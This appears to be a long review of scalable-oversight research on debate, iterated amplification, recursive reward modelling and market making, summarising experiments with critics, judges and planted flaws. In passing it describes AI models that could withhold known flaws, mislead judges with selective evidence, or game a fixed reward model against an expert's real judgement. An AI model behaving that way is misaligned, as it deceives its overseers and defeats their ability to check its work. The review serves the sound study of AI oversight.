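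Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when given only the problem and the answer. The judge must also check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them as testimony. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two. The critic in the gpt-oss pair was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better.

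This weakens a common argument for debate, that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Every model in the study was better at checking than at solving, including those in the pairs where debate failed. But this advantage also helps the judge, and a critic has little to add if checking is easy enough for the judge to do alone.

With only five pairs, however, this explanation is a hypothesis. Each pair met both conditions or neither, so the study cannot show whether either alone would be enough. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and general ability might explain both the better criticism and the better checking. Before relying on debate, a developer could measure both conditions on a sample of problems with known answers, though this is harder for tasks where nobody knows the answers.

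When debate worked, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A supervisor who trusted the critic could let it make the decision, so nearly matching it is mainly useful when the supervisor can't trust it and the judge's checking provides some protection. The experiment did not test that protection very hard, because nobody had trained the critic to mislead.

The rebuttals had no measurable benefit. Judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who saw the full debate, and their verdicts matched 94–99% of the time in the successful pairs. A simpler method, in which one model answers, another criticises once and the judge decides, therefore seems to give the same benefit. The complexity-theory argument for debate relies on long chains of replies to let a weak judge settle hard questions, but these results are evidence only that one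 good critique helps. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still be useful for training, which they did not test.

### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

In Carro and colleagues' October 2026 study, people recruited online chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words.

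The 507 human judgments are spread over five conditions, so each result rests on far fewer. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who only read a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). With assigned consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Judges chose between two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with the correct general belief about the topic and half with the mistaken one, to see whether debate corrects mistaken judges or misleads correct ones. The starting scores are therefore a poor measure of how much the public knows. The debate group happened to start almost nine points below chance, so its accuracy would have risen by that much if everyone in it had guessed the second time.

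The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed by tossing a coin, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The debate group's final score was only about nine points above the consultancy group's, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size.

Other results make a real benefit more likely. Some people read a debate and then discussed it with other participants. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this was not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.118), and discussing it did not raise accuracy further. When people who had read a debate were at least 85% confident in their verdict, they were right 75% of the time, but this covered only 28% of the judgments. A supervisor could act only on confident verdicts and leave the rest open.

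Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had another group read a debate on one question and then answer a different one about the same topic. For example, after a debate about US policy on supersonic airliners, a judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the final score was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction). They point out that this score was very close to that of people who answered the question they had read about. However, the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so it is weak evidence that the benefit carried over.

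Rahman and colleagues examined judges' existing beliefs in a 2025 study of claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They divided human and model judges into those with mainstream views and those with sceptical ones. Carro's later study follows this approach, but each of its participants judged only one debate, so that one debate couldn't affect how someone judged the next.

Debate helped some model judges and hurt others. Small open-source models did worst. Google's Gemma-3-4B, for example, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debates. Among the commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly without an implanted belief. With an implanted belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%.

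These results broadly fit the conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose. A commercial model that already answers 85–93% of the questions correctly may have about as much knowledge as the debaters. A very small model may have a lot to learn but be unable to assess the arguments. Carro and colleagues did not measure either condition, so this is only a possible explanation. The human judges had a lot to learn and at least some ability to assess the arguments.

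### Letting the experts settle it themselves

If the weakest judges cannot make use of a debate, it might be better to give them less to judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow from human mediation. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the conversation and answers.

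The researchers compared this with debate on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions, using only questions that exactly one of the two models initially got right. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B were the judges.

| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate, with each model holding to its first answer | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
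| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did no better here than picking one of the two answers at random. It also did worse than showing the judge both models' independent arguments, so letting the models respond to each other seems to have made judging harder for these judges.

The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judge on each set of questions scored 6.3 points higher on average with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the stronger judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn something from the conflict between two experts that is lost when the experts settle it first. They tested this with only one pair of experts, but the result matches Elasky's, where debate helped the more capable pairs.

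Disagreement resolution mostly leaves the decision to the two models instead of the judge. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The method's accuracy therefore depends mostly on how often the models settle on the right answer through discussion. The better model in each pair was right on 64.6% of these questions before any discussion, so a judge who knew which model to trust could have been slightly more accurate by accepting its first answer.

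Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and generally reason reliably. They say a fundamentally dishonest model would be a problem for both debate and their own method, disagreement resolution. But debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing a lie. In disagreement resolution, the judge will nearly always accept a wrong answer if both models agree on it.

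## How has iterated amplification been tested?

In iterated amplification, the supervisor works out an answer with the model's help, rather than judging arguments that models have prepared, as in a debate. The model then trains on that answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed this method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks too large for any person to do or judge alone, such as designing a city's transit system.

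### The procedure

1. The supervisor gets a hard question, thinks of an easier one whose answer would help, and puts it to a copy of the model.
2. After reading the reply, the supervisor asks another copy a further question, and so on up to a fixed number.
3. The supervisor combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that answer when someone asks it the original question directly.
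5. The improved model helps with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

A small puzzle shows how this can build up. Eight numbered boxes each contain a note naming the box to open next.

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 4 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The supervisor can look up single notes and wants to know where four moves from box 1 lead. An untrained model answers at random, so the first round has to use questions the supervisor can answer alone. To find where two moves from box 1 lead, the supervisor looks in box 1, which points to box 4, and then in box 4, which points to box 7. The model trains on many such answers, with different starting boxes and notes, until it can answer two-move questions immediately.

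In the second round, the supervisor splits the four-move question into two two-move questions. It asks one copy of the model where two moves from box 1 lead and gets 7. It then asks another copy where two moves from box 7 lead and gets 2. The supervisor answers 2, and the model trains on that answer. Once the model can answer four-move questions directly, the supervisor can use it to answer eight-move questions. Five rounds are enough for any number of moves up to 63, with an extra look-up when the number is odd.

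In the actual procedure, the rounds overlap and the supervisor does only a small part of the work. A second model learns to imitate how the supervisor splits questions and combines replies, and it produces the training answers. The finished model answers each question directly, without splitting it, and may use a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient.

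The procedure resembles the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. A search that uses AlphaZero's current network finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network learns to imitate them. AlphaZero's training can be checked against who won each game, but amplification has no outside check, so if the supervisor combines answers badly, the model learns the mistake.

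### Puzzles with a program as supervisor

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five tasks, including a version of the box puzzle with up to 64 boxes. A hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions into simpler ones.

| Task | How the program splits it | Times consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the notes for up to 63 moves | Into two halves | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by two others | Find the other two values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
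| Find the label on a group of connected points | Find a point nearer the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fix one open digit as 0, then as 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

Models trained with amplification learned these tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, though amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. Instead of the tens of millions of correct answers used in ordinary training, amplification used far fewer examples, which showed how to split the questions.

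Mistakes can accumulate because a combined answer is usually right only if every part is right. If the model gets 95% of two-move questions right and its errors are independent, about 90% of the four-move answers it trains on will be right. In these experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next, and training remained stable.

The experiments contain no knowledge gap of the kind that sandwiching requires. The model started from random settings and had read nothing, so it had no knowledge for the supervisor to draw out. It worked with a vocabulary of at most about 30 symbols. The experiments also automatically supplied correct answers to the smallest questions, such as what a note says, whereas someone who consults a pretrained model about contract law may be unable to check even the smallest parts of its answer. The results show that a model can learn a hard task from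 a supervisor who can only split it up, but Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence on whether people can split up real tasks.

### People who each see one piece

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied iterated amplification with human participants, without training any models. Ought (2018) describes a web app, Mosaic, in which people answered questions by passing smaller questions on to others. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of smaller tasks.

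In a related experiment, people took turns on maths problems, each picking up where the last had stopped. One participant described receiving ten pages of notes on earlier attempts and needing ten minutes just to read them. In a later comment on *Solving math problems by relay*, an observer wrote that the groups found the problems hard, and that it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

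In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers. A judge had to decide what a Pitchfork music critic thought of an album but could read only 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read the review proposed different answers, and one was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave rival answers to each one, and a new judge with the same reading limit chose between them.

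This resembles debate, except that no judge sees the whole argument. It is also relevant to amplification, because a supervisor could use such verdicts to reward a model instead of giving it answers to imitate. Ought had not shown that it worked reliably. One review led to 42 smaller questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and had still not produced an answer after more than two months. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, as in the structured physics debates.

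*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports the most informative experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. At least four judges rated each step, ideally without seeing the other steps, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

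Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full argument split among them, the method was right about 34 of 49 claims (69%). It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones. These results are biased upward because Ought chose the passing mark and the way of combining ratings after seeing the data. Three other settings gave 55%, 59% and 67% accuracy, while rejecting every claim would have given 51%. The method was not clearly more accurate with two-level arguments than with one-level arguments, although the approach depends on deeper trees being able to settle harder questions.

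Some errors came from quotations that looked convincing on their own. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review suggested that they were older (one was a college graduate, for instance), but no short quotation made this clear.

### Summaries of whole books

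Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained language models on a real task, summarizing books, which they split into pieces. They used two sizes of GPT-3, the larger with 175 billion parameters. The books were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, preferably at chapter or paragraph breaks. The model summarised each passage. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. These two steps were repeated until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds of combining. At each level, the model's input also included as many of the preceding summaries as would fit.

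Raters first wrote summaries for the model to imitate and then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. These comparisons provided the reward for RLHF. Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had just summarised. For a passage, that was the original text. At higher levels it was a set of model-written summaries, so a rater could approve the summary of an entire novel without reading any of the novel. This saved time, because reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average and summarising it took another hour, which together was more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

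Wu and colleagues tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020 that the models had not seen. Two people read each book in full and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because each step inherits the mistakes and omissions of the ones below it. If an important fact had an 80% chance of surviving each summary, it would have only a 41% chance of surviving four. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president. Another summary said that a man in *Pride and Prejudice* had asked for the heroine's hand in marriage, when the chapter makes clear that he was asking for a dance. The model had seen only a passage from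 the chapter, and a rater with the same passage could easily make the same mistake.

Training at the higher levels did not improve summaries of whole books. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first summary combining them did about as well as one trained at every level. The last version of the largest model trained at every level was worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not say why. One possible reason is that raters agreed less when the summaries they were given were less coherent. The researchers would have liked raters to treat these summaries as an aid and go back to the book when something looked wrong, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

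Wu and colleagues regard their method as a form of amplification with fixed splits. They note that it can also count as recursive reward modelling, since lower-level summaries help people evaluate higher-level ones. They did not train a model to go straight from a book to its summary, which the 2018 procedure would require.

The task was too long for the raters to check as a whole, but the model had little advantage over them on any piece because both worked from the same text. Its extra knowledge sometimes led to errors, as when it summarised a prequel to *The Hunger Games* and added characters who appear only in the original trilogy. The project therefore shows that people can train a model on a very long task one piece at a time, but it provides much less evidence about supervising a model that understands the pieces better than they do.

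### An unbuilt design with a real gap

One proposal for a sandwiching project would create such a gap. The model answers questions about a document that nearly fills its memory, while each rater sees only a snippet of about 200 tokens. William Saunders, one of the researchers behind Ought's experiments, suggested a way to approach this task by training three models:

- A judge model learns from the raters to tell whether a snippet supports an answer.
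- An evidence finder reads the whole document and earns its reward by picking the snippet that, according to the judge model, best supports a given answer.
- An answer selector earns its reward by choosing an answer for which there is good evidence.

Other people could read the whole document to score the results. But there may not be enough room to improve on simpler methods, because just prompting a model, or training it on documents short enough for the raters to read, might work nearly as well.

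The design would probably fail on questions that need several pieces of evidence. Suppose one clause of a contract allows cancellation after a breach, and another, 40 pages later, says late delivery is not a breach. Someone who sees only the first clause would wrongly conclude that late delivery justifies cancellation. If the snippets had to show both clauses, the raters would need a way to combine them, which this design does not provide.

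Training could also make misleading snippets more common, because the evidence finder is rewarded for convincing the judge model and no other model is rewarded for supplying the context. A quotation like the one about rich kids would earn a high reward. A second evidence finder could look for snippets against the answer, which would turn the design into a kind of debate, but Ought's judges still made this mistake when they had quotations from both sides.

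### Prompting a model to split a task

Developers often prompt a model to break a problem into steps. That can improve its answer, but it is not training by amplification unless the model then learns from the combined answers.

EleutherAI, an open research group, prompted GPT-3 to solve arithmetic problems with nested brackets. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, it got 17% and 2%. To turn this into amplification, researchers would train GPT-3 to give the stepwise answers directly, then use the improved model on deeper problems. They would probably need to remove errors from the training answers first, since about a third would be wrong even for the simplest problems.

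Reasoning models do learn to plan and work in steps, but usually from verifiable rewards, which rely on automatic checks. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, learned this way. Amplification is meant for questions that can't be checked automatically.

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used amplification to train a model that knows more than its supervisors. In the closest recent experiment, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles. They had Google's Gemini split a question, answer the parts it was confident about, and leave the rest to a person. The questions covered tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, and nobody trained a model on the results.

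The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. But on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with it. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not prove the help caused the drop. Still, splitting a question does little for a supervisor who accepts the model's answer to every part.

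### Tasks that may not split

The main objection to amplification is that some tasks cannot be divided into parts that people can handle separately. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which small details gradually reveal love or resentment. No single detail is important enough for a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the summary of the book. In a mystery, a detail may become important only 200 pages later.

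Better splitting would solve part of this problem. Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of summary using 100 questions about long stories. Ordinary summaries contained a correct answer to 10 of the questions. When the model saw the question at every step and could keep whatever was relevant, its summaries contained a correct answer to 29. But this only helps if someone knows what to ask beforehand, and a reader may not realise that a book is about resentment until the end.

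Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification can work without a perfect division of labour, as long as several copies of the model, coordinated by a person, do at least slightly better than one copy alone. The copies can work one after another. For a transit plan, some might estimate costs while others look for risks or for passengers the plan would serve badly. The person then decides how much each consideration matters. Human organisations often achieve more than any one member could, despite internal politics that copies of a model don't have.

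Employees, however, usually know what the whole project is for and can spend years learning their part of it, while Ought's judges had only a few hundred characters to work with. The judges' poor results are therefore only weak evidence against amplification with larger pieces, and the success of organisations is equally weak evidence that very small pieces would work. Each round of amplification splits a question only once, into parts that the current model can already answer, so those parts can be quite large. But the larger they are, the more the supervisor has to rely on answers that nobody can check directly.

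The idea still appears in developers' plans. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes turning questions that are too hard to supervise into ones that people can hopefully supervise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervision by field of expertise instead of splitting the task, and uses labels that rule out a wrong answer without identifying the right one.

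*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* argues that people will struggle to split very complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger model to split them into parts that a model of roughly human ability can judge. Someone would still have to check that the parts add up to the whole, and the judges of one of Ought's arguments missed that they did not. The argument claimed that a critic was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the film had such a message and that the critic was excited to see the film spread. Both could be true, but the critic was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its message.

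## How has recursive reward modelling been tested?

In recursive reward modelling, the supervisor only has to evaluate finished work, with help from models trained earlier, whereas amplification needs a supervisor who can split up a task. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed the scheme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) for work that people cannot assess alone, such as machine code or a complex corporate network.

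### The procedure

1. People train a model with ordinary RLHF on a task they can judge.
2. The trained model helps people evaluate a second model's work on a harder task. It might summarise the work, for example, or look for mistakes.
3. The second model trains on these assisted ratings.
4. The second model helps people evaluate a third, and so on.

Training a model to write fantasy novels with RLHF alone would be very slow, because a rater would have to read a whole novel for every rating. Helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. These tasks are each easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them.

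Recursive reward modelling relies on evaluating a task being easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" means working out the answer. Asking for an explanation as well usually solves this, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If the helpers report on plot and grammar but nobody checks for plagiarism, the model may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues suggest training another model to point out missing checks. They leave open whether errors would accumulate. If a helper overlooks some kind of mistake, the next model could learn to make it, and that model would then become a helper itself.

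### A plan and its worst flaw

Suppose one model, the planner, proposes a 200-page plan for moving a hospital's patient records to a new computer system over one weekend. A second model, the critic, reports the worst flaw it sees, which is that the pharmacy's software can't read the new format. The supervisor can't review the whole plan but can ask the pharmacy to open a sample file. If the file doesn't open, the supervisor rejects the plan, which rewards the critic and penalises the planner. If it opens, the plan passes and the planner gets the reward.

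Let φ(x, y) be true if the supervisor approves plan x after checking objection y. The planner can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y φ(x, y).

In words, there is a plan that survives every objection. But the supervisor hears only one objection, so approval is weak evidence that the plan survives the others unless the critic is good at finding the worst flaw. A further level would add a model that helps the supervisor check the objection.

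The same formula describes a debate that ends after one reply, but in debate both sides train on a judge's verdict about who won. Recursive reward modelling keeps people more closely involved. They can rate a plan on a scale, and the help they get doesn't have to be an objection or even text.

In recursive reward modelling, the supervisor divides only the evaluation into smaller parts, and the planner can find its plan by any method. Amplification would instead require the supervisor to divide the planning itself into smaller questions, and the model would learn to imitate the combined answer. Leike and colleagues still class their scheme as a form of amplification, with rewards in place of imitation.

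### Planted flaws in summaries

Two OpenAI studies tested a single level of AI help. Their models date from 2022 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labellers listed all the flaws they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some labellers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit.

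Labellers listed about 50% more flaws with help than without it. They criticised 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But these results could just mean that people accept more complaints when they see more of them.

To check this, the researchers asked some labellers to write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw, and to record the flaw. Other labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones. Help therefore hardly changed the share of invalid critiques, but it raised their number because labellers wrote more critiques overall.

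Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. They also had little need for the model's knowledge, because they could read the source text and the task took them at most about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a positive result on such an easy task might not carry over to harder ones.

The critic learned by imitating critiques that people wrote, without reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore tested whether a helper is useful, but not whether RLHF produces a good one.

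### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can help only with the flaws it mentions. To estimate how much a model leaves out, Saunders and colleagues measured the quality of its answers in three ways:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers, and the researchers keep the one that it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how serious each stated flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.

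Suppose 50% of single answers are good, and this rises to 65% when answers are selected using the model's own ratings and to 58% when they are selected using its critiques. The seven-point difference is the gap between discrimination and critique. It means the model's ratings contain information about quality that its critiques don't convey.

Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries and for a logic puzzle. The gap for summaries stayed about the same size as models became more capable. On addition and multiple-choice reading questions, selecting answers by critique worked better than selecting them by the model's ratings.

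A gap does not prove that the model has identified a specific flaw, because it might only be recognising a writing style that often goes with poor summaries. The method also cannot distinguish a model that is unable to explain a flaw from one that withholds it, and a supervisor would need to know which. For summaries, the quality scores came from labellers, who had missed many flaws in the other experiment.

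### Planted bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they already knew the bug, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it.

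McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on new planted bugs and on natural ones that a contractor had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on planted bugs and 63% on natural ones.

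The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. Reviewers who started from the critic's draft, and could delete or edit its comments, wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than reviews people wrote alone.

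The researchers also had the critic review a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor thought the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

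The comparison is uneven because the critic selected the answers that were reviewed again, while the 6% comes from a check that didn't use this selection. Some contractors may also have believed false criticisms. But if even part of the difference is real, ordinary raters had approved many answers with serious faults.

As in the summary experiment, the critic may have helped more through thoroughness than through knowledge. McAleese and colleagues thought reviewers missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they were unfamiliar with the subject, such as a particular Python library. The code was also short and never spanned several files.

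Nobody then trained a coding model on the assisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare models trained on ratings made with and without such help, but would be expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, but warned that critics could introduce consistent new errors. They call their work only the first step of recursive reward modelling.

### When the helper is wrong

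More recent studies have looked at how people use a model's help when the model is mistaken. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on cases where the model had low confidence in its own ratings. On the cases the model got wrong, people did worse when they saw its judgment, evidence and reasoning than when they had no help. Showing them two outputs with contrasting judgments seemed to reduce this problem.

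*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 questions the model was unsure about. Help that showed people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly. On the questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

A critic that names a specific flaw may do less harm than a model that offers a verdict, because people can check whether the flaw is real. But they have to check it. In Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic debates, a critic helped only the judges that tested its claims.

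### Critics of critics

Another way to deal with invented flaws is to have a second model check the first one's criticism. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that scores mathematical proofs and lists their flaws. It was at first rewarded for matching experts' scores, so it could get full reward for giving a bad proof the right score even if it invented the flaws. The developers then trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and used its feedback to train the first model.

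*EnGRICH* (2026) trains a "Meta-Critic" on critiques written by people, then uses it to reward a reward model for writing good critiques. The resulting reward model did better on seven benchmarks and gave better results when the researchers used it to train another model. Both projects include a trained second level of criticism, but both also relied on training data from people who had assessed the work directly, so neither tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

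Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether further levels of critique help human judges. They proposed that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer, and that each further level is easier still. They did not train the models to criticise for this experiment.

Wen and colleagues first had 32 graduates criticise one another's work. At the first level, one person read two answers to a question and wrote a critique with an answer of their own. At the next, another person read both answers and two such critiques, and so on. On 64 school maths questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% for the original answers to 82.5% after one level, 90.6% after two and 93.8% after three.

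Part of this gain came from combining more people's work. A majority vote among seven original answers, which took about as much effort as the third level, scored 85.9%. The last improvement, from 90.6% to 93.8%, was a difference of two questions. The critics and the people they criticised had similar abilities, so there was no knowledge gap between them.

The researchers then used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model in place of the earlier participants, on harder maths questions and an English reading test. They removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The table shows how often people chose the correct answer.

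| Model and test | Alone | With two model answers | With answers and critiques | With critiques of the critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, maths | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Larger model, maths | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Smaller model, English | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Larger model, English | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Average | 39.1% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

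Wen and colleagues regard these results as promising because people were usually more accurate than the model outputs they had just read. But nearly all of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Adding critiques raised the average by only 2.3 points, and adding critiques of the critiques lowered it by 0.4. The scores are consistent with 64 judgments each, in which case one judgment changes a score by about 1.6 points. Critiques of critiques may have a small benefit, but the experiment does not show one.

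Models did not benefit much from more levels of critique either. When both answers were wrong, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached the right answer in only 1.1% of its critiques, and further levels barely changed this. These models are now old, and current ones may be much better at critiquing.

### How many levels have researchers tested?

Wen and colleagues tested two levels of help for human judges who actually knew less than the models, which appears to be the most anyone has tried under those conditions. On the English test, people alone scored 34%, while the models' answers were right 52% or 66% of the time. The second level did not help on average, and the researchers did not train a model on the resulting judgments.

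The full procedure would use assisted ratings to train a model, then use that model to help people rate the next one. No published experiment appears to have completed this cycle across a real knowledge gap. The book-summarisation project by Wu and colleagues used several levels of summaries, but its model had little advantage over the raters on any one piece. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a problem-solver and its critic using a judge's verdicts, but the judge was another model, and at first there was no knowledge gap.

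*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a theoretical model of oversight with more levels, in which a trusted AI system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability at each step but creates more chances to fail, so the researchers look for the number of steps that makes the whole chain most likely to succeed.

For example, suppose direct oversight of the strongest system would work 60% of the time. Three smaller steps that each work 90% of the time would all succeed about 73% of the time, which is better. If each step worked only 80% of the time, all three would succeed about 51% of the time, and direct oversight would be the better choice. This calculation assumes that a failure at one step ruins the whole chain. Leike and colleagues hoped that later training steps could reduce mistakes from earlier ones, but no experiment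 so far has measured how well that would work.

### Impossible or only expensive?

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) study the problem of supervising work that an expert can judge, but that a model produces in far too great a volume for the expert to read. They distinguish this from the problem of supervising work that no available supervisor can judge.

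Researchers trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment research experiments. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, writing detailed comments on a sample of the outputs and giving each a score. A cheaper reward model, based on the model being trained, learned from this feedback and rated the rest.

Training against a fixed reward model worked only for a while. The model in training then learned to raise its score from the reward model in ways the expert did not value, and the expert's scores began to fall. Ye and Benton therefore kept collecting new comments from the expert and used them to update the reward model during training.

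The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered, with a model trained directly on the expert's scores as the ceiling. The story writer, Qwen3-8B, recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert ratings, and all of it with 3 times fewer. The research planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer. Training against the weaker reward model without any expert feedback recovered 8% of the gap for the story writer and 39% for the research planner.

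The written comments were important. When the story writer's reward model learned only from the expert's scores, the expert's ratings of the stories started to fall within 200 training steps of each update. A reward model that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both comments and scores.

These are large savings, but the expert knew more than the model in training, which is the reverse of the knowledge gap that recursive reward modelling is meant for. The summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues was also mostly about saving effort, since the labellers could have found the flaws by reading more carefully, and the code experiment was partly about saving effort. If no expert could judge the work, Ye and Benton's method would have no reliable comments to learn from, and no expert scores to show when the reward model had stopped working.

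## How has market making been tested?

Nobody appears to have published a full test of market making, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in *AI safety via market making* (2020). In this scheme, a critic tries to change the supervisor's mind, whereas the critic in recursive reward modelling helps the supervisor rate finished work. A second model learns to predict what the supervisor will finally conclude.

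### The procedure

1. The predictor reads a yes-or-no question and predicts what probability the supervisor will finally give to "yes".
2. The adversary, which can consult the predictor, writes an argument meant to shift this prediction as far as possible in either direction.
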